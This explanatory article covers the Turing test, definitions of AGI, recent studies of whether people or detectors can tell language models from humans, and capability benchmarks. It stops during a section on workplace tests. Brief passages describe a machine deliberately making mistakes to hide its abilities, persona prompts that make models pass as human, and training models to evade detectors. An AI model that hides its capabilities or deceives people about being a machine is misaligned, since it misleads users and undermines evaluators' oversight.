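# Will machine intelligence become indistinguishable from human intelligence, and is it only a matter of time?

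## What does "indistinguishable from human intelligence" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or planning a journey. Since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, some researchers have expected machines to match people at all of these. Many people now think it is only a matter of time before machine intelligence is indistinguishable from human intelligence. Others think that computers lack something minds have, or that such a machine is possible but would cost too much to build or run. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "indistinguishable" has at least four meanings here and "a matter of time" rests on four separate claims. Two people can therefore disagree about the prediction even if they agree about every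 existing machine.

### Turing's imitation game

The usual starting point is *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which the British mathematician Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" He thought that answering it would require settling what people ordinarily mean by "machine" and "think". That would come down to an opinion poll, which he found absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

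In the first version of Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and must say which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, probably best by telling the truth. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, he also gave the woman's part to a man. In the simpler version that most people now call the Turing test, a judge exchanges text with a hidden person and a hidden machine and must say which is the person.

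Players in Turing's imitation game type their answers so that voice and appearance don't affect the result. Turing saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh. Almost any subject is allowed, though, and his sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness takes about thirty seconds to add the numbers and answers 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't mention the error, but some pages later he explains that perfect arithmetic would give a machine away, so a well-programmed player would make mistakes on purpose. Doing well at the game is therefore not the same as being capable, because a capable machine may have to hide some of its abilities.

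Turing also made a forecast, which people often mistake for the pass mark. He believed that by around 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The machine would therefore need to fool the interrogator only three times in ten, whereas a judge who tossed a coin would be wrong half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage and the time limit as adjustable parts of the test, which Turing fixed only for his prediction. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges at a competition, and the announcements that it had "passed" make sense only if the forecast is read as the criterion.

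Turing was more cautious about the full game. In a 1952 radio discussion, which the philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said success with no questions barred was "at least 100 years" away. This does not contradict the earlier date, which was for a much easier test of five minutes with an average judge.

The pass mark is still unsettled. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that Turing set neither a duration nor a number of games, and scholars have scored the game in at least three ways: by the 70% figure in Turing's forecast, by whether the machine beats chance at seeming human, and by comparison with the man in the original game. If judges pick the machine as the human in 40% of games, it meets the forecast's figure but fails to beat chance, and the result of the comparison depends on how well men do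 at passing for women. Turing was clear that success was enough for him to say that a machine thinks, but that failure proved nothing, because an intelligent machine might simply be bad at imitating people.

### The machines that play it now

Turing doubted that anyone would write a program by hand that could win the imitation game. He estimated that sixty programmers working at his own rate of a thousand digits a day would need fifty years. He preferred to build a simple "child machine" and teach it, which is closer to how today's systems are made.

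A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very large web of simple arithmetic units with adjustable connections. Developers train it to predict text, then train it further to answer, reason and act. Given some text, it repeatedly adds a plausible next token, a piece of text that is on average about three quarters of an English word. Companies measure and price the use of their models in tokens.

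Training is the computing that developers do once to make a model, adjusting its connections using an enormous body of text. Inference is the computing that the finished model does each time someone uses it. A model may be very expensive to train and cheap to use, or the reverse, so "too expensive" is ambiguous unless one says which is meant. The amount of computing in both is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a whole day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

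### Four senses of "indistinguishable"

The sense closest to Turing's is conversational indistinguishability, meaning that judges cannot tell the machine from a person in an exchange of a given kind and length. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. An expert looking for weaknesses may find one that an ordinary user who is just chatting would not notice. Rapaport concludes that there is no single Turing test, only various Turing-like tests. A stricter standard requires the machine to pass for a particular person rather than a generic human. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a game in which the machine must do this in front of that person's own friends.

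Capability parity, by contrast, means that a machine does as well as people across the range of tasks people can do, whether or not it resembles them. Turing saw that a machine might match people in capability without resembling them. He considered it a very strong objection to his game that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is quite unlike what a person does. He pointed out that a man pretending to be a computer would immediately fail at arithmetic.

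Economic parity means that a machine does a job as well as a person at no greater total cost. If a system drafts contracts as well as a lawyer, but the computing and checking cost more than the lawyer's fee, it has reached capability parity on that task but not economic parity.

Results for OpenAI's models show how far these senses can diverge. In a 2025 experiment cited by Wellyanto and colleagues, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it had a persona prompt, meaning instructions to play a particular kind of person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored the earlier GPT-4 at 27% and the later GPT-5 at 57% on a scale where 100% stands for the abilities of a well-educated adult. Both models got zero for storing new long-term memories, an ability that a judge hardly tests in a few minutes of chat.

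The remaining sense is that a machine has the same inner workings or experience as a human. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson applied this standard in 1949, when he refused to equate machine and brain until a machine could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken strictly, this standard leaves each of us unsure that anyone else thinks, and that we assume other people do out of polite convention. He doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss a machine as a contrivance if it could defend the wording of its sonnet under questioning.

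That is a decent reason for treating similar behaviour alike, but behaviour alone cannot show that the internal processes are alike. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a huge table of ready-made replies, one for every turn a conversation could take. It would talk like a person but only be looking up replies. Some theorists answer that no such table could work in practice, and Turing and his colleague Max Newman thought the search might take thousands of millions of years. Block's machine is therefore no practical threat to the test, but the example shows that very different processes could in principle produce the same behaviour. We can look for differences in mechanism by examining the inside of a machine, but even then we have no agreed way to detect experience. Turing granted that consciousness is mysterious but denied that anyone must solve the mystery before asking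 how well machines can play his game, and we can likewise study questions about ability and cost without solving it.

### Artificial general intelligence

Companies and newspapers usually frame the question around artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. The term's meaning has changed over time. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, recalls that in the 1990s, a low point for the field, a small group who still wanted to build real thinking machines used the term for their goal. Generality is separate from level of intelligence, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first LLMs were already general, though barely articulate. By some older definitions AGI arrived years ago, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023. Many people now use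 the term for something well above the human level, and others use it to ask whether a machine is conscious.

Current definitions differ in what they measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts a similar collection into families.

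| Whose definition | What the system must do | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Perform most economically valuable work at or above human level | Capability parity, for paid work |
| A large survey of AI researchers | Accomplish every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Economic parity |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities | Capability parity, without physical skills |
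| The AI researcher François Chollet | Pick up skills efficiently on unfamiliar tasks | Capability parity, in learning |

None of the four requires that the machine pass for a person.

The term "human-level" does not supply a test by itself. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ enormously, and that there is no standard list of tasks, no agreed way to add up abilities, and no fixed allowance of time and tools. Hendrycks and colleagues deal with this by adapting psychological tests used on people and giving each of their ten abilities a tenth of the score. That makes the result measurable, but the equal weights are a choice, and other weights would give other scores.

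Aguilera Briones used rival definitions of AGI to test the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the family of definitions that measures task performance. It did not hold under three other families, and the economic family could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One author did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results should not carry much weight today. The split among them is harder to dismiss, because the definitions measure different things. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced "the AGI era" with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

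### Four links in "a matter of time"

For human-level machines to be only a matter of time, four things have to be true: a computer could match human intelligence, people can find out how to build one that does, somebody can afford to build it, and someone will want to. A person who is 90% sure of each, given the ones before it, should be only about 66% sure of all four.

Enthusiasts mostly try to show that a computer could match human intelligence. Turing argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between definite states, so thinking needs no special hardware. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose dispute that this extends to human minds. They cite Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system contains true statements it cannot prove, and argue that human mathematicians escape this limit.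 Turing's short answer was that nobody had shown that people escape it. Rapaport finds no generally accepted argument that any essential part of cognition is beyond computation, though he leaves conscious experience as a possible exception. The philosopher John Searle is often grouped with Lucas and Penrose, but he argues only that running a program cannot amount to understanding, however human the resulting behaviour.

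Whether people can find out how to build such a machine is a question about research. Turing called the problem "mainly one of programming", but he also illustrated how hard it is to copy a mind by watching it. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its replies what it would do next. Training avoids some of this difficulty because developers do not need to know the rules a network ends up following. Sceptics think present methods still lack something. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole Internet.

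Someone could accept everything so far and still object that such a machine would cost too much. Turing's argument about mimicry set aside "considerations of speed", and speed costs money. Developing the machine might cost more than any firm or government will spend, or running it might cost more than employing the people it would replace. This objection deserves more attention than it usually gets, because proving that a machine is possible doesn't answer it.

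Critics also doubt that there will be demand for humanlike machines. They argue that buyers pay for work, so if resemblance to humans adds nothing to the work, nobody has a reason to fund it. Turing made a similar point about a narrower case. He thought it might be possible to make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, but that any attempt to do so would be idiotic. Use can also lag far behind ability. Sarma and colleagues point out that American factories waited two to four decades after first adopting electricity for sector-wide productivity gains, though they add that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

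Time can bring discoveries, cheaper computing and new customers, but it cannot make a computer do something that no computer can do even in principle. How much each of these requirements matters also depends on the sense of "indistinguishable". A machine that can pass for a person in a short typed chat needs far less investment than one that matches people at every job for the same price.

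## Can people still tell a machine from a person?

Judges in typed chats could until recently pick out a language model told to act like a person, but they can no longer do so reliably. In 2023, more than 1.5 million people played "Human or Not?", an online game in which they chatted with a partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that players guessed right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot.

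Players in that game chatted with one partner at a time and could compare it only with their idea of how people chat. The three-party game should be harder for the machine, because the judge talks to a person and a machine side by side and knows that there is one of each. In earlier three-party tests, judges correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

### Five minutes and fifteen minutes

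The largest three-party experiments are by two cognitive scientists, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who recruited nearly 500 people. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reported two studies with five-minute games, one with 126 students at the University of California San Diego and the other with 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) added a study with fifteen-minute games and 205 Prolific workers.

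Judges used a split screen to chat with both witnesses at once. Some models received only a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the judge they were human and gave them recent news and details of the study. Others also received a persona prompt, which told them to be an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. To check that judges were paying attention, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules.

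The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Machine and prompt | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific workers, 5 minutes | Prolific workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | – |
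| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both five-minute studies, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it had the persona and in 36% when it did not. The models' need for instructions is unsurprising, since companies do not normally train their assistants to pass as people. Still, the minimal prompt did describe the game and their goal. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can seem human but are less able to work out what that takes.

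GPT-4.5's score of 73% suggests that judges did see a difference between it and the people, since they would have split evenly if they had seen none. But they usually took the machine for the person. Jones and Bergen say this happened because judges compared each witness with their own idea of what people and AI systems are like, and GPT-4.5 fitted the idea of a person better than most real people did. They add that the human witnesses might have done just as well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

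The fifteen-minute study partly answers the complaint that five minutes is too short. The typical conversation grew from eight messages to 22, and judges still did no better than chance against GPT-5 or Llama. But OpenAI had by then withdrawn GPT-4.5, the model behind the 73% figure, so nobody knows how it would have done over fifteen minutes. The best comparison is Llama, which Prolific workers judged at both lengths. Its score fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either fall could be due to chance, but both are in the direction we would expect if extra time helps judges a little.

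Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games. They tested knowledge or reasoning, which Turing had expected them to do, in only 12%. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective approaches, probably because the models' training text is full of descriptions of them. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for breaking a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges.

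Some judges also decided a witness was human because the witness didn't know something an AI would know, and they were right more often than most. Some even took ELIZA for the person because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Knowing more about language models, or using chatbots often, made no consistent difference to accuracy. The students were somewhat better judges than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus life, but most of them still took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human instead of the fellow student.

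### Games with no time limit

By contrast, 36 of 37 judges correctly identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026), first released in January 2025. The researchers tried to follow Turing's instructions as literally as possible. They set no time limit. They excluded computer science and philosophy students from the main game because Turing said in 1952 that judges should not be experts on machines. People at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand played 37 games with the machine and, for comparison, 37 of Turing's original man-and-woman game. The sample is small, but judges guessing at random would do this well less than once in a billion attempts.

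Temtsin and colleagues think the time limit explains why other researchers got different results. Players in both of their games took more than five minutes on average. They argue that judges tend to ask simpler questions under a deadline, and that a chatbot can use up the time with long replies. They also object that researchers who run the game online can't control the players' surroundings.

The age of the model explains the gap at least as well, because judges caught models of that generation in short games too. GPT-4o with the minimal prompt passed for the human in only 21% of Jones and Bergen's games. Temtsin and colleagues themselves describe a seven-minute test in which judges caught ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten. Prompts also matter, since GPT-4 with a good persona prompt had earlier passed for human in 54% of one-to-one chats. Separating these causes would require testing an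 old and a new model with the same kind of judges, each with and without a time limit.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested one of the missing combinations, a newer model with no time limit. They ran their games in Finnish in May 2026 with GPT-5.2. They expected the model to fail because models have seen much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In earlier imitation games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had trouble passing as majority Finns.

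In the Finnish games, a judge sent a written question to a person and to the model, read both answers, and made a provisional choice before asking the next question. Segersven and Henttonen gave GPT-5.2 the same game description as the human players and had it write its own instructions, rather than writing a persona for it. They added only that each answer should be about as long as the human's. So by 2026 a model could do at least some of what Bergen had found lacking and work out for itself how to seem human.

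Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass because it does not differ significantly from chance. That rule favors the machine when there are few games, since a small study can easily miss a real difference. Without the undecided judges, 17 right out of 33 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 35% and 67%. This is still far below the 97% that Temtsin and colleagues found, so removing the time limit is not enough by itself to expose a current model. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but players also had to answer questions, and a typical judge asked only five.

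Finnish judges went wrong mainly by trusting colloquial language. Segersven and Henttonen scored each approach by subtracting the share of wrong judgments from the share of right ones, so 0 is chance level. Half of the judges started with language, but judgments that relied on slang, grammar or typing errors scored −0.35. One judge, for example, took a missing comma and the Finnish counterpart of "gonna" as signs of a person. Judgments based on memories, tastes and feelings scored 0.14, and those based on the known weaknesses of language models scored 0.29.

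Segersven found a different weakness in an earlier game among rock climbers. The model got climbing slang and facts right, but it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This suggests judges who share first-hand experience of a subject may be better at spotting a machine than strangers making small talk.

### Has the difference vanished, or do judges miss it?

When judges do no better than chance, either the machine's text is the same as human text, so no judge could do better, or it contains differences that these judges overlook. We can find out which by giving the same text to a different kind of judge.

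In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell human answers from AI answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony and misunderstanding. The questions asked what a character meant or why the character did something. The researchers collected written answers from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5, kept only the correct ones, and paired human answers with AI answers. More than 3,800 people each judged one pair. Half had to pick the answer written by the human, and half the answer written by the AI. Each model also judged the pairs that contained its own answers.

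Zhao and colleagues measured performance with a statistic called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which separates a judge's ability from a judge's habits. Someone who always picks the first answer shown, for instance, will be right half the time without any ability. For the judges who were looking for the human answer, let H be how often they chose the first answer when the human had written it, and F how often they chose the first answer when the AI had written it. Then

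d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The value of z is 0 for a proportion of 50% and about 1 for 84%. Judges who cannot tell the answers apart choose the first one equally often in both cases, so their d′ is 0.

If a judge doesn't favour either position, F equals 1 − H, so z(H) is half of d′ and H is the proportion of correct judgments. People looking for the human answer scored a d′ of 0.27 against GPT-5, which gives a z(H) of 0.135, or 55% correct. GPT-5 scored 2.01 on the same task, which gives 1.005, or 84% correct. Many textbooks define d′ differently when a judge chooses between two items, dividing it by the square root of 2, so their conversion would wrongly give 58% and 92% here. The 84% figure is approximate and probably too low, because Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each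 pair of answers from only a few judgments, and their correction for perfect scores stops any pair from going above about 2.56.

People were much better at spotting GPT-4 than GPT-5. When asked to pick the human's answer, they were right about 71% of the time against GPT-4 (d′ = 1.10) and 55% against GPT-5. People asked to pick the AI's answer did better against both models, but their accuracy also fell, from about 75% to 65%. This effect of the question's wording is strange, because with one answer from each source, identifying the human's answer also identifies the AI's.

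The answers still differed. A simple statistical classifier that used twelve features, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, identified the source correctly 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. GPT-4's answers had been recognizable mainly because they were too long. GPT-5's were about as long as people's, but had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. People still gave weight to length, which no longer helped, and made little use of the new clues. GPT-5 used them well, although its explanations of its choices were often wrong about whether a clue had suggested a person or a machine.

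These were single answers, however, not conversations. Judges could not ask follow-up questions, and nobody had told the models to sound like people. A persona prompt that asked for typing errors and loose punctuation might remove the clues the classifier relied on.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in real conversations. It gave automated judges the transcripts of 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original human judges were right in 55% of these games. GPT-5.5 was right in 76%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, in 89%. GPTZero relies largely on how predictable each word is to a language model, because machine text tends to be more predictable than human text.

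Persona prompts made the models harder to identify, both for people and for language models acting as judges. Human accuracy was 69% against models without a persona and 40% against models with one, while GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 93% to 58%. GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same. The persona evidently changed what the models talked about and how they came across, but left statistical patterns that readers don't notice. However, GPTZero was right about ELIZA only 59% of the time, because ELIZA's text does not resemble a language model's. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified ELIZA correctly every time.

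Typed text from machines still differed from text written by people, but people were missing the difference. How long that will last is uncertain. The automated judges in this comparison were newer than the models they were judging and may have seen text from those models in training, so they might do worse against the models of late 2026. A developer could also train a model to evade detectors. For most purposes, whether people can tell the difference matters more than whether detectors can, because people chatting with strangers online don't usually run a detector.

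### Voices and images

With speech, by contrast, people were better judges than AI models. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45% and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several models called nearly everything human. So machines are not better judges in general, and people could still hear differences in speech that they might have missed in a transcript.

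People have lost most of their ability to tell AI-generated images from real ones. The research group Epoch AI reported on December 3, 2026, in a summary on its *Our latest work* page, that US adults recognise images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, an earlier Microsoft study by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, found 62% accuracy over about 287,000 judgments. People did best with portraits and worst with landscapes, so accuracy can depend considerably on which pictures a study uses. Someone who doubts a picture can also only look at it again, whereas a judge in a chat can test the other party with new questions.

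### Passing for a particular person

For their Personal Imitation Game, Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one of the authors, using ten years of that author's private messages. They tested it on 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. When the system competed against the real author, judges correctly chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds. When it competed instead against a friend pretending to be the author, judges preferred the system in 7 of 10 rounds.

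Neither result differs significantly from chance, and the samples are too small to tell us much. A score of 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so the author's friends may have been guessing or may have been fairly good at recognising the author. The rules also made the impersonator harder to detect. Players discussed a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, for up to ten minutes, and they were not to ask personal questions that would give the answer away, although a suspicious friend would ask those questions in real life.

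Other evidence suggests that imitating a specific person remains difficult. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a separate project, the Individual Turing Test, in which a volunteer's acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. The imitations failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. They also report work by Peng and colleagues on "digital twins", models that receive a person's answers to more than 500 questions and then predict that person's other answers. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people and did only modestly better than a model that had no information about the individual.

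The low correlation shows how a model can sound like people in general without capturing what makes one person different from the rest. But the correlation comes from surveys, not conversations, and a twin could copy someone's writing style while getting that person's opinions wrong.

### The Kurzweil-Kapor bet

The best-known plan for a stricter test is a 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil says one will. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and goes to the winner's chosen charity. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed in 2014, Kurzweil did not claim victory. He found the program poor and expected a long period of dubious claims.

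*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of the bet. Three judges each interview four candidates by text, one computer and three people the judges do not know. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The candidates may invent life histories. A committee chooses the judges and the human candidates. Kurzweil and Kapor each join it or name someone to take their place, and those two members choose a neutral third.

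The computer has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must say that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the three people. Even a machine that nobody could tell from a person might fail the second condition in a given trial. The judges would be ranking it by chance, so it would come in the top half of the four candidates about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour. But Kurzweil doesn't have to rely on one attempt, because each session has at least three trials and he can call for sessions before 2029 if he finds the money for them.

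None of the experiments so far meets these terms. The bet was still open in October 2025, when 525 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, in response to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. The middle estimate on a related Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was May 10, 2029, months before the deadline. A play-money market, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, put the chance at 52% in late 2025. These forecasts are about a year old, and forecasters have to guess how the committee will run the test as well as how good the machines will be.

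A two-hour test may be harder for a machine to pass, partly because small clues can add up. The human d′ for a single answer was 0.27, which corresponds to 55% accuracy. If every answer supplied independent evidence of that strength and the judge combined it perfectly, d′ would grow with the square root of the number of answers. After 50 answers, d′ would be about 1.9 and the judge's accuracy would be 83%.

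Experiments have not found that longer conversations make judges more accurate. In Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between accuracy and length for their automated judges either. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), where people tried to tell real group discussions on social media from simulated ones, length had no significant effect. This is probably because extra evidence helps only judges who interpret it correctly. A Finnish judge who takes slang as proof of humanity will not correct that mistake by seeing more slang, and will probably become more confident.

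A two-hour chat is also unlikely to defeat a machine by overloading its memory. In Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, judges and witnesses typically exchanged 44 messages in total, each no longer than 300 characters. At that rate, two hours would produce fewer than 20,000 words, which current models can easily process in full before every reply.

A long test gives a skilled judge time to try to expose the machine. The judge can ask about an invented childhood again in a different way, teach the candidate an unfamiliar game and see how its play develops, or try one method after another to make it disregard its instructions. Most of Jones and Bergen's judges did nothing like this, and they had no practice and no prize for being right. Kapor's representative on the committee can push for judges who know how to do it.

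Those judges will probably have to tell the machine from the person unaided. The rules require judges to be human, define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, and count an external computer as an enhancement. That seems to rule out running the transcript through a detector such as GPTZero, so judges who want to use the clues that detectors find must learn to spot them. Frequent chatbot users may already be learning to do this. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to find GPT-5's answer, frequent users did better than others and paid attention to the right clues, which were punctuation and typing errors. Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether judges can learn by letting them practise and telling them after each game whether they were right.

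## How much of what people can do can machines now do?

A machine can pass for a person in a typed chat without being able to do most of what people do at work. Capability parity is a broader standard, and at the end of 2026 AI systems meet it for only some kinds of task. They do mathematics better than nearly everyone, and they can work out an unfamiliar computer game in fewer moves than a typical person. They finish some freelance projects to a professional standard, but still often fail when a task calls for judgment. There is much less evidence about physical work, or about whether a model could learn a job over several months.

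### Mathematics

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level math problems. When a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the test cannot show how much more the model could do, so unsolved problems are now better evidence.

Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best known figure was 246 for more than a decade until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. A more capable internal OpenAI model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion always have solutions that stay smooth. Astra then formalized and verified the proof, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*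 (2026). Very few people could have obtained even the result on prime numbers.

### Unfamiliar games

Mathematicians have written down a great deal of what they know, and models train on it. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 instead tests the ability to learn from experience in a new situation. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to discover the rules and even what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. To set the human baseline, the organizers recruited about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

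ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on these games with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The difference comes from what the model can remember. At each step, software sends the model the current state of the game, and the model reasons and chooses an action. The software then sends a new request. In the standard setup, the model has to decide what to write in its notes, and it loses the rest of its reasoning before the next request. In the adapted setup, the software also returns the model's hidden reasoning from earlier steps, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

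With the standard setup, Astra's score rose from 17.5% to 62.7% when ARC Prize raised the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum. With the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort, including none. This suggests that Astra could work out the games but lost track of what it had worked out. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning.

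The adapted setup is probably the fairer comparison with people, because people do not forget their reasoning after each move. ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard setup, and using that setup also lets it compare different companies' models on equal terms. Although people can solve all the games, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored only 48%, not 100%, on the public ones. Even Astra's lower score may therefore be above the human average, though it comes from a different set of games.

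With its reasoning kept and its effort at the maximum, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure, because a machine might need far more exploration to solve a game. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra an AGI. The games are small and self-contained, and the same action always has the same effect in the same situation. Each game also has a fixed goal, whereas outside such games people often have to decide what the goal should be.

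Learning a game quickly is also different from mastering it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on Slay the Spire, a long strategy video game in which the player builds a deck of cards. Astra won 98% of runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. In the sequel, which models know less about because it came out in 2026, Astra won 35% at the hardest setting, against about 95% for top players. These players have had far more practice than the people who tried ARC-AGI-3.

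### Freelance projects

Most benchmark scores are hard to relate to human ability. Astra scored only 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist questions from many fields, but probably no single person could do as well. Trials of real work are more useful for judging parity because they compare the machine's output with what a client or employer would accept from a person.

The best-known trial is the Remote Labor Index, which Yue, Wang and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It contains 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. AI agents, models that can use software and work through many steps on their own, attempt each project from start to finish. Evaluators then decide whether the result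 is at least as good as a client could expect from a professional. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard, so an agent gets no credit for doing half of a project well.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, automated six of 240 projects (2.5%). By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had automated about 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the rise may come from the software around the models, which the Center also improved for its mid-2026 tests.

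The automation rate gives every project equal weight, however, and some are much bigger than others. Manus's six were worth $1,720 in total, according to Scale AI, the data company that helped create the index. That is about 1% of the value of all the projects. If Fable 5 also did best on small jobs, it could do less than 15.8% of the work by value.

Scale AI analysed the 2025 agents' failed submissions and found that 45.6% had quality problems that a client would not accept. Another 35.7% included incomplete or unusable files, such as videos that stopped early or empty folders. Better software can fix many of these file problems. Poor quality is harder to fix, because the agent has to recognise that its work is not good enough.

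### Work inside an organisation

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do its staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research project design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

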